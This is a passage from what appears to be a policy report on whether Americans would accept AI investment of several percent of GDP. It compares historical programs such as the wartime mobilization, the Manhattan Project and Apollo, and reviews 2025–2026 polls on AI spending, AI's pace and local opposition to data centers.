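The telecom boom followed a similar course. Companies borrowed heavily to lay cable, and many failed after share prices fell in 2000. A huge accounting fraud at the phone company WorldCom helped persuade Congress to tighten financial reporting rules in 2002, but the new law did not limit how much companies could spend on networks.

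These cases suggest that Americans will tolerate private investment of several percent of GDP without agreeing to the total amount invested. They also suggest that a backlash may come only after investors have lost their money, when it can do little to restrain the boom.

### The Second World War and the highways: the public paid openly

US defense spending rose from under 2 percent of GDP in 1940 to about 37 percent in 1944, while household consumption fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The government had to move workers, steel and factories out of civilian production and stop households from bidding for the goods that remained.

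Taxes covered a little under half the cost of World War II in the United States, and the government borrowed most of the rest. Congress extended the income tax to people with ordinary wages, and the number of taxpayers grew from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. From 1943, employers withheld the tax from each paycheck. About 85 million people bought war bonds. A bond was easier to accept than a tax of the same size because the buyer would get the money back with interest.

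There were still too few goods for the money people had to spend, so the government capped prices and required shoppers to hand over ration coupons as well as cash for sugar, meat, gasoline and other goods. It also halted production of some civilian goods. Carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942 and switched to tanks and aircraft.

Rapid growth made the war much easier to afford than a share of 37 percent suggests. Real GDP rose by about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944, partly because the Depression had left many workers and factories idle. If output grows by a factor G while a program's share of it goes from s₀ to s₁, the output left for everything else changes by the factor

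G × (1 − s₁) ÷ (1 − s₀).

For the war this is 1.75 × 0.63 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.1. By this measure, the country had about a tenth more output left for other uses in 1944 than in 1940. (Official statistics probably flatter wartime output, because the government set the prices of the weapons it bought.)

The same formula gives a less favorable result for AI. On the fastest path in the previous section, AI investment rises from 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026 to 10.7 percent in 2031. If real GDP grows 2 percent a year, the factor is 1.10 × 0.893 ÷ 0.982, or almost exactly 1, so output for all other purposes would not grow over those five years, although imported equipment could ease the constraint for a while. If GDP grows 4 percent a year, that output would rise by about 11 percent. A large AI share would therefore be much easier to accept if AI had already made the economy grow faster.

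The interstate highways show how a democracy can fund a smaller program for decades without an enemy to justify the spending. A 1956 law raised the federal fuel tax from 2 to 3 cents a gallon and put the money in a fund for roads. The federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of the interstates, and the routes crossed nearly every state, so most members of Congress could show their voters a local benefit. Drivers paid the tax in small amounts and could see the roads it funded.

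A country can support a national program while residents oppose the parts planned near them, as happened with highways in the United States. In 1959, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to cancel seven of the ten freeways planned for the city, and residents of other cities fought highways through their own neighborhoods.

### The Manhattan Project: the public didn't know

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that building an atomic bomb would cost $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes a letter in which Bush wrote that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". He proposed that Roosevelt ask Congress for discretionary funds without saying what they were for. According to Wellerstein, Bush also feared that no committee would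 believe the bomb was more than science fiction. Secrecy therefore hid the project from skeptics in Congress as well as from Germany.

The Manhattan Project's early money came from the president's special funds. When the project outgrew them, officials told a few congressional leaders about it who could get appropriations through and keep their colleagues quiet. In 1944 Congress authorized $800 million in an innocuous clause that only eight legislators understood, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Officials turned Senator Harry Truman away when he tried to investigate the project. Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise it on the House floor but eventually gave way (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*).

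Without open debate, the plan for the Manhattan Project could change a great deal. The cost reached about $2 billion, five times Vannevar Bush's estimate, and the purpose shifted from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan. A few scientists on the project tried to start a discussion about the change, but its leaders never took their proposals seriously.

The US government could hide the Manhattan Project partly because it was a small part of a war that the public already supported. The bomb accounted for about 0.7% of US spending on the war (Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). At its peak, the project employed about one in a thousand Americans, most of whom didn't know what they were making.

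Most AI spending goes to industrial plant, as it did in the Manhattan Project. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, accounted for 84 percent of the project's spending through 1945, while the design laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent. But AI spending would be much harder to hide. Listed companies report their capital expenditure every quarter, and people living nearby can see a data center. A government might conceal the purpose of its own models, or a few billion dollars in a defense budget, but it could hardly conceal spending of several percent of GDP in peacetime.

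### Apollo: most people thought it cost too much

Apollo had less support in polls from the 1960s than Americans now remember. In 1961, after President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the moon, 33 percent of respondents supported the plan and 58 percent opposed it, according to a Gallup poll cited in Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*. In 1964, Gallup found that only 26 percent wanted the country to "go all out" to beat the Russians to the moon.

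*Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects polls from throughout the 1960s. Majorities consistently said Apollo was not worth its cost, except in July 1969, during the first moon landing, when 53 percent said it was. Throughout the decade, between 45 and 60 percent thought the government spent too much on space. Respondents often named space among the first programs to cut, and preferred to spend the money on job training and on fighting pollution and poverty.

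Launius warns that answers about space budgets depend heavily on the wording of the question, and some of his figures are hard to reconcile. He says about 80 percent of the public has favored the status quo in space funding since 1965, yet also reports that a third wanted cuts in the summer of that year. Still, polls by several organizations found similar results on whether Apollo was worth the money.

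Apollo went ahead because the president and Congress wanted to beat the Soviet Union and because the public objected only mildly. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA, "I am not that interested in space." He complained that the program had wrecked the budget and said only the race with the Soviets justified the expense.

Funding peaked in 1966, three years before the moon landing, as the Vietnam War and urban poverty competed for attention. In the summer of 1965, about twice as many people wanted to cut the space budget as wanted to increase it, and three and a half years later the ratio was almost three to one. In 1970 NASA cancelled its last three planned landings. Public opinion may not have caused the cuts, though. Launius later concluded that public support mattered less to NASA than most people assume and that a small base of supporters sustained its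 programs, according to the abstract quoted in Cowing's *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal* (2018).

Voters may not respond to a program's share of the economy. In one of the later polls, from 1997, respondents guessed on average that NASA received 20 percent of the federal budget, when it actually received about 1 percent. If people misjudge AI spending as badly, a rise from 2 to 4 percent of GDP may matter less to them than a single news story about a power bill.

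### Covid-19: a large loss that nobody budgeted

The economist Jones (2025) estimates in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The country lost this output because people stayed home and businesses did less. Nobody moved the money into another program, so this is a different kind of cost from the others in the table. The estimate also leaves out the trillions of dollars Congress borrowed for relief payments, which shifted much of the burden from the people who lost income to future taxpayers.

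Jones uses the pandemic to argue for spending more on protection from AI. In his model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the chance that AI kills everyone, η is the percentage by which that chance falls when spending on protection rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. If δ is 1 percent and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP. Jones's full model gives 15.8 percent with his preferred inputs and an average above 8 percent over many combinations of inputs, but it gives zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

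These are estimates of what people should pay, and Jones doesn't try to predict what they would vote for. He acknowledges that the comparison with Covid has many limitations, that the pandemic was short, and that few people regard the 4 percent as ideal. Much of the loss came from people protecting themselves from an immediate danger, and a tax to prevent a disaster that might never happen would be harder to pass.

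His argument also concerns spending to make AI safer, which is a tiny part of current AI investment. A voter who accepted it might well want less money spent on building frontier models, unless building them first seemed the best protection.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

The seven cases suggest why people accept large costs, but they can't prove it. All of them went ahead, so a condition they share may be just as common among projects that failed to go ahead. They are all American, and the Manhattan Project was part of the war, so they are not seven independent cases. The war combined a visible enemy, an expected end, full employment and heavy borrowing, and nobody can say how much support the government would have kept if one of these had been missing. The cases also don't show a political limit. Americans accepted defense spending of 37 percent of GDP in 1944, and they might have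 accepted more.

The energy program of the 1970s is a somewhat useful counterexample, because it never received a large share of the economy. President Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge of the age apart from preventing war, but federal spending on energy research peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter of Apollo's share. Support for the program fell when oil prices fell in the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service points out that energy research had several conflicting goals and had to produce technology that private customers would buy. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each had one clear goal and one customer, the government. AI looks more like energy research in both respects.

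A visible threat seems to matter most when taxpayers have to pay. Foreign enemies helped to justify spending on World War II, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but railroad and telecom investors needed only the hope of profit. The United States has a rival in AI, China, but no AI event has yet alarmed the American public the way Pearl Harbor or the first Soviet satellite did.

Jobs are another weak point for AI. The war employed almost everyone who wanted work, and railroad building employed about a tenth of the non-farm workforce. The Manhattan Project and Apollo employed far smaller shares, but they cost far less. AI construction creates jobs too, but much of the equipment comes from abroad. Many of the buyers also hope that AI will let them employ fewer people, whereas workers in tank factories had no reason to think that the tanks would take their jobs.

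AI compares best with past programs in how its costs are spread. Every large program covered here made its cost easier to bear or harder to see, through land grants, payroll withholding, bonds, a gasoline tax of a few cents or a secret clause. Private financing does the same for AI, as long as the costs stay out of household electricity bills.

Mobilization for the Second World War ended in 1945 and the Apollo program reached the moon, but AI development has no fixed end, which may become its biggest difficulty. Railroads could stop building and keep most of what they had. Ulmer's figures imply that in the early 1870s their track and equipment lost less than 2 percent of its value each year. AI hardware may lose a quarter of its value each year, the rate Wachter and Wachter assumed in the work discussed in the previous section. At that rate, a country with AI hardware worth 8 percent of GDP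 would have to spend 2 percent of GDP every year to maintain that amount. Voters who had accepted a few years of heavy construction would find that the spending had to continue after the boom.

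## Would the American public choose to spend more on AI?

Published polls of Americans don't seem to include a question about what share of the economy or the federal budget should go to AI. The closest questions are about whether the government should invest more or less in AI than it does now, and they don't specify an amount or a tax to fund it. Most other polls are about people's opinions of AI itself. Those opinions are mostly negative, but they indicate less about support for spending than one might expect.

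### Polls on public money for AI

The most neutral question comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign policy research group, and the polling firm Ipsos. In June 2025 they asked 1,022 adults whether the federal government should increase, maintain or decrease its investment in advanced technologies like AI and quantum computing. Smeltz and El Baz report in *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* that 19 percent chose an increase, 22 percent the current level and 17 percent a decrease, while 41 percent said they didn't know enough to answer. Mentioning quantum computing probably raised that last number, because 79 percent of respondents were unfamiliar with it. Among people who had an opinion, a third wanted more investment.

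Five months earlier, the polling firm TIPP got a very different result when it asked 1,478 adults whether the government should invest more in AI to stay competitive with China. Issues & Insights' *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) reports that 54 percent said yes, 18 percent thought current investment was sufficient, and 12 percent wanted the government to stay out of AI development. The mention of China probably raised support. TIPP was also polling within days of a stock market fall that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. The result shows that a majority can favor more public money for AI when a rival is in the news and the question doesn't mention the cost.

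Before that scare, the idea was unpopular. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) asked American adults about a list of policies. More people called increased government funding of AI research a bad idea than a good one. Respondents also rejected a ban on new AI research and a tax on the use of AI models. These answers suggest that the public tolerated AI development but didn't want to pay for it.

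Broader questions about science get more support. Research!America, a group that lobbies for research funding, found in *National survey shows Americans want president and Congress to assign higher priority* that 6 in 10 Americans wanted Congress to put more tax dollars into science and technology. The group's president took this as support for leading the world in AI, but "science and technology" also covers cancer research and weather satellites. Voters seem much less willing to give the money to AI companies. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes them as deeply skeptical of multibillion-dollar federal AI contracts.

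### Questions that force a choice

A few pollsters have asked respondents to choose between helping the AI industry and something else. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, asked 6,594 people what the government's priority should be as AI grows. One option was to fund new jobs and basic benefits for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited tech companies' profits. The other was to give tech companies incentives to keep innovating and outcompete the world, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 58 percent chose helping workers, 20 percent chose the incentives for companies, and 22 percent were unsure. Even Donald Trump's voters preferred helping workers, by 50 to 24 percent.

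The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors faster innovation, called the survey a campaign tool. Its *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the question assumes a conflict between workers and companies, and argues that technology that raises productivity has usually raised living standards for most people. ITIF also complains that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of an economy rigged for the elite and ended its report by measuring which videos about AI win votes for Democrats.

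ITIF is right about the wording. Each option bundles several things, so someone who wanted both job programs and research subsidies couldn't say so, and few people will choose an option that mentions eliminating American jobs. ITIF's complaint about priming is weaker, because Blue Rose asked whether the country is rigged for the elite in a separate survey three months earlier and offered the opposite view as an alternative.

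Other wordings also produce little support for subsidies. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, asked how the United States should keep its lead over China. Export controls and security requirements that would slow China down were preferred by 45 percent, while 25 percent preferred subsidies and lighter regulation to speed America up (AIPI, 2025). This question is also flawed, because it ties subsidies to deregulation and so loses anyone who wants only the subsidies. But it does not mention job losses or profits, and only 27 percent of Republicans chose the subsidy option.

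| Poll | What respondents chose between | More money for AI | The alternative | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues & Insights, January 2025 | More federal investment to compete with China, or no increase | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| AIPI, January 2025 | Subsidies and lighter regulation, or export controls | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Smeltz and El Baz, June 2025 | More federal investment in AI and quantum computing, or the same or less | 19% | 39% | 41% |
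| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Incentives for tech companies, or help for displaced workers | 20% | 58% | 22% |

People are more willing to spend money on protection from AI. CSAIP, a policy group that works with Blue Rose, tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 respondents, who read short arguments for and against each policy and then had to support or oppose it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 had more supporters than opponents, and that job and training programs did best. Including opposing arguments partly addresses the concern that the questions were loaded. The survey covered taxes, income support, jobs and ownership, but not funding for AI development.

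In June 2026, the survey firm Verasight let people pick as many policies as they liked from a list. According to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 39.9 percent chose taxing AI companies and data centers to pay every American a dividend, and 35.9 percent chose removing tax breaks for data centers, both of which would take money out of the industry.

### What Americans think of AI's pace and effects

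In October 2026, 64 percent of adults told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing too fast, while 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* also reports that about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Majorities gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Only about half gave it to promoting innovation, the goal closest to spending more on AI, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

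Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same majority in February, with 63 percent choosing "too quickly" and 2 percent "too slowly". AP-NORC's 8 percent may be higher than Pew's 2 percent because of the answers offered, since 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. In both polls, very few Americans want AI to move faster, which would be the purpose of a large increase in spending.

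Views of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by phone in March 2026, and 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The decline may have stopped since then. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people twice in 2026. In the spring, 42 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and in the summer 39 percent did, a change within the margin of error. But the center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to new data centers nearby rose by 12 percentage points over the same months. Resistance to AI construction can evidently grow even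 when people's views of AI don't change.

Because survey answers depend so much on wording, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that Roser considered high quality. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. Wording mainly changed how many people took a middle position. In a June Pew survey, for example, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally.

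Some other surveys are closer to even, so campaigns for and against AI spending could each find polls that favor their side. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that 42 percent of voters expected AI to be more helpful in the future and 39 percent more harmful. Blue Rose's results varied with the question. On AI's future development, 44 percent of people were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic, but on its long-term impact on society, only 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic.

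### Differences by party and age

Democrats are more negative about AI than Republicans in most polls, but the size of the gap varies a great deal.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | Not reported | About 50% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Negative view of AI | 56% | 48% | 33% |
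| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | AI's effect on the country will be negative | 41% | 46% | 36% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| TIPP, January 2025 | Government should invest more in AI to compete with China | 53% | 49% | 61% |

The NBC figures come from Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), the YouGov figures from YouGov (2026) and the Annenberg figures from Annenberg's full results. The gap between YouGov's and AP-NORC's results on Republicans' comfort with AI's pace is too large to be chance alone. Republicans may have grown more comfortable between the two polls, or the pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans.

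Republicans are therefore more likely to support AI spending, but most of them want more regulation of AI, and in AIPI's poll they were only 5 points more likely than Democrats to choose subsidies. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party to handle AI.

Opinions of AI also vary with income. In April 2026, 54 percent of voters in households earning at least $100,000 had a favorable opinion of AI, compared with 43 percent of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. Those households are more likely to own shares in the companies spending on AI, but they would also pay a large part of any income tax that funded the spending.

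Young adults have become wary of AI faster than older adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults, reports that 55 percent of people under 30 are now more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that age group has been. The share of people under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of people under 30 expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over.

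YouGov and Blue Rose found the opposite pattern. In YouGov's poll, 28 percent of respondents under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18 percent of older respondents. The youngest adults were the most optimistic on one of Blue Rose's questions. Both firms use online panels that people choose to join, while Pew, Annenberg and Quinnipiac select people at random. Young people who sign up for online surveys may like technology more than others their age. If the random samples are right, young adults, who would pay taxes for the longest time, are now among the least enthusiastic about AI.

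### Why disliking AI doesn't settle the matter

Many of the people who worry about AI also use it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51 percent had used AI to research a topic, up from 37 percent a year earlier, even as opinions of AI got worse. But people who use AI often tend to view it less negatively than people who don't use it. Annenberg found that among people who used AI many times a month, 29 percent rated its effect on the country as positive and 29 percent as negative, compared with 9 percent and 54 percent among those who hadn't used it. Causation could run in either direction, since people who distrust AI have less reason to try it.

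But 63 percent of the frequent users also said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 60 percent opposed a new data center in their area, almost as high a share as among non-users. People can value a chatbot and still see no reason to subsidize the company behind it, and those who think AI is moving too fast may want safety rules but have no view on how much companies invest.

Most polls also don't make people choose between goals, as a budget would. AP-NORC's respondents could call every goal very important, and many must have chosen more than one, because four goals got majorities. Polls about budgets usually ask whether the government spends too much, too little or the right amount on something. AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs* used this method in June 2025 for items such as border security and foreign aid. The answers can at least be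 used to rank items, and AI would face strong competition. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want the government to spend more on social programs* reports a survey in which 67 percent of voters said the government spends too little on health care.

Public support for caution on AI can give way to a preference for speed when a poll question names a more serious consequence of caution. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup poll in which 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues described a more serious consequence, that countries like China might take the lead. Only 35 percent then chose responsible development, while 43 percent chose to stay at the frontier. The two questions differ in other ways too, and opinion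 may have shifted between them, but the stated consequence probably explains some of such a large gap.

Specific details can also increase support. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the political consulting firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering questions aloud in spring 2026. They were skeptical about AI in war when the question was abstract, but a plurality approved when interviewers described how the military had used AI to pick targets in Iran. People who reject "more money for AI" in a poll might accept a particular program with a stated purpose. They might also reject that program once they heard what it would cost their household. No pollster seems to have told them that cost.

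Opinions on AI are moderately stable. Among people who answered both of Annenberg's surveys, the correlation between their spring and summer answers on AI's effect on the country was 0.64, so the spring answers account for about 41 percent of the variation in the summer answers. Many people gave a different answer after four months, although the national totals barely moved. Views on how much to spend are probably less stable, since two-fifths of the Chicago Council's respondents had no opinion on that.

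### Would voters pay now for benefits later?

Supporters of AI spending mostly promise future gains, such as faster growth and new medicines. In a survey experiment reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that support for a policy fell when its benefits would arrive later. The main reason was doubt that the benefits would ever come, either because the policy might not work or because later politicians might break the promise. They found little sign that people were simply impatient.

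The two reasons have very different effects on what a voter would demand in return. Suppose a policy costs a household C today and might pay it B in T years. If p is the chance that the household assigns to getting the money and r is its yearly discount rate, it should agree when

p × B ÷ (1 + r)^T ≥ C.

If a household pays $1,000 now for a benefit promised in ten years, and its discount rate is 3 percent, it needs a payoff of about $1,340 to break even when it fully trusts the promise. If it thinks the promise has a one in three chance of being kept, it needs about $4,000. In this example, distrust raises the required payoff far more than the wait does.

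Many Americans distrust claims about AI's economic benefits. In March 2026, Blue Rose asked 2,716 people whether they trusted the claim, made by leaders in government and the technology industry, that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone. Thirty-six percent trusted it and 56 percent did not. In the 2024 survey by Dupont and colleagues, people readily named higher productivity as a possible benefit of AI, but just 7 percent thought higher wages were likely. Voters who expect the gains to go to someone else have little reason to support spending more on AI, even if they think the gains will be large.

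Election results support the same conclusion. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. This is stronger evidence than a poll because it rests on how people voted. But voters who don't reward spending won't necessarily punish it. Congress can fund a program that few voters care about, as it did with Apollo, provided they don't object very much.

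Medical research is the most likely exception to the public's reluctance. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm, by 57 to 16 percent. In a 2026 survey by Research!America, 7 in 10 said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favored more spending on medical and health research, according to Albany CEO's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (2026). A federal program to find cures with AI would start with far more goodwill than a program to build frontier models, but it would also be much smaller. If Congress doubled the roughly $48 billion annual budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, and spent all the new money on AI, the increase would be about 0.15 percent of GDP, less than a tenth of what companies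 already invest in AI in the United States.

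## Why do people oppose data centers, and what would change their minds?

Many Americans can object to a data center planned near their home, though few will vote on how much the country spends on AI. The public was about evenly split on having a data center nearby in August 2025, but a year later most polls found a clear majority against it.

### How fast opposition grew

Heatmap Pro, the research service of an energy news site, provides the best measure of how opposition has changed because it has asked registered voters the same question four times. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), the share who opposed a new data center near where they live rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 51 percent in February 2026, seven in ten in May and three-quarters in August. The share who strongly supported one fell from 13 to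 4 percent over the year.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans opposed a local AI data center in March 2026, while 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant in response to a similarly worded question. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has not exceeded 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001.

Surveys from two universities also found majorities against local data centers. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months and was highest, at 70 percent, among adults under 30. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, found 65 percent opposed and fewer than 20 percent in favor.

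ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports the lowest recent figure for opposition. In the survey, conducted by the London pollster Public First, 46 percent opposed a data center in their community and 26 percent supported one.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Proposed site | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18, 2026 | 1,000 adults | AI data center in their area | 71% |
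| National Security Institute | June 2026 | 3,200 adults | AI data center in their local area | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | 61% |
| Heatmap, in NationofChange | August 8–13, 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | New data center near where they live | 75% |
| ITIF | August 8–12, 2026 | 2,007 adults | New data center in their community | 46% |

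Heatmap and Public First were polling in the same week, so a change in opinion can't explain the 29-point gap between their results. Part of the gap probably comes from people without a firm view, since 28 percent of Public First's respondents took neither side. But even in Public First's poll, data centers came last among ten kinds of local development, well behind warehouses and power plants. When Public First described nearby land with no other viable use, 49 percent preferred to leave it empty and 33 percent preferred a data center.

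Support has fallen even in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. Development Docket's *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the share of voters comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026.

### Is it only a matter of "not near me"?

In early 2025, voters were far more willing to have data centers built somewhere in the country than near their homes. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tracked registered voters' views on building them in three locations, most recently in a survey of 2,702 people.

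| Where | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% support, 14% oppose | 45% support, 42% oppose | 36% support, 53% oppose |
| In their local area | 51% support, 26% oppose | 36% support, 52% oppose | about 25% support, 65% oppose |
| On property near their home | 37% support, 40% oppose | 23% support, 64% oppose | about 18% support, 73% oppose |

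Support for building data centers nationally fell by 29 points, while support for building them near people's homes fell by about 19. Building them farther from people's homes would therefore satisfy fewer voters now than it would have in early 2025.

Other pollsters find more support for building data centers nationally, though it still isn't strong. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a January 2026 survey of 2,093 adults for POLITICO, in which half supported building more data centers in the United States. When asked about one within three miles of their home, 37 percent supported it and 28 percent opposed it. In August, Public First asked about building more data centers to train AI models, and respondents split almost evenly, with 31 percent for and 33 percent against.

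### The reasons people give

When Gallup asked opponents of data centers to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs, including utility bills. Sixteen percent named pollution, in which Gallup includes noise. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 14 percent expressed a negative view of AI.

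Utility bills rank higher among people's worries when the pollster supplies the list. In *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), Blue Rose Research showed people random pairs of worries and asked which was worse. Respondents chose higher utility costs in 64 percent of the pairs that included them, pressure on local governments to give up public land or farmland in 60 percent, and approval without meaningful input from residents in 58 percent.

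Secrecy bothers people about as much as money does. In July 2026, Morning Consult polled 2,202 registered voters for ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, about six possible effects of data center construction. Seventy-seven percent were concerned about higher bills, and the same share were concerned about deals made without public input and about subsidies of unknown cost. Water worried 74 percent and noise 73 percent. Because the figures are so close, the poll mostly shows that people who dislike data centers agree with any complaint about them.

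The complaint about secrecy has some basis. Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers* describes a review of nearly 50 regulatory proceedings between utilities and data centers, in which many agreements were confidential. Residents can't check whether a company pays its share if they can't read the contract.

Pollsters disagree about how much of the opposition is about AI. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, used a randomized experiment to compare data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities but use a data center proposal to judge the whole AI industry. Similarly, 42 percent of Public First's respondents supported more data centers for online banking, streaming and photo storage, 11 points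 more than for training AI.

Change Research found a much smaller effect from mentioning AI. Respondents who were told that data centers power technologies such as AI gave nearly the same answers about local sites as those told only that data centers store and process data, although by April 2026 many voters may have thought of AI without a reminder. Annenberg's respondents also turned against local data centers during months when their views of AI stayed the same. Dislike of AI may explain why data centers are less popular than warehouses, but that dislike doesn't easily explain why data centers lost so much support in 2026.

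The share of people who blame data centers for higher power prices rose from 28 percent in summer 2025 to 53 percent in early summer 2026, according to Heatmap findings cited in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the energy think tank NCEA.

### The Salata study: prices or quality of life?

People may cite electricity bills because bills are easy to name. Researchers at Harvard tried to get around this problem by measuring which beliefs go together with support. In November 2025 the pollster YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility nearby would affect local quality of life, lasting jobs, the economy, pollution and the price of power. It also asked how they would feel about having each of four types of facility near them. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) converts these answers to a scale from 0 (strong opposition)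 to 1 (strong support). Petrochemical plants scored 0.37, data centers 0.51, car factories 0.57 and e-commerce warehouses 0.61.

Two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 58 percent expected more pollution, but nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs. People who thought a data center would lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. When the researchers took the other four beliefs into account, the link with prices shrank by about half. The link with quality of life was nearly three times as strong as any other. (Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) gave the ratio to electricity prices as two.)

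If the remaining 18-point link were entirely causal, and cheaper power led everyone who expects higher prices to expect lower ones, support would rise by roughly 12 points (0.66 × 18). By comparison, opposition in Heatmap's polls rose by 33 points in a year.

The result for quality of life is harder to interpret, because people who already dislike a project will tend to say it would make the area a worse place to live. Their answer may partly restate their opposition rather than explain it. The survey also came before most of the 2026 shift. But Gallup's data give the result some support. Opposition was 78 percent among people worried about the environment and 52 percent among those who weren't, a gap of 26 points. Between people who did and didn't worry about the cost and supply of energy, the gap was only 8 points.

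### How a data center can raise a household's bill

Electricity bills still matter for policy because companies and legislators have designed most of their remedies around them. Ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility's electricity rates, can pay for a data center through energy prices, capacity prices and the cost of new power lines.

Grid operators use the cheapest power plants first. When a data center adds to demand, they have to use more expensive plants too. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant in use sets the price that all the plants receive, and the utility or retailer passes the higher price on to its customers.

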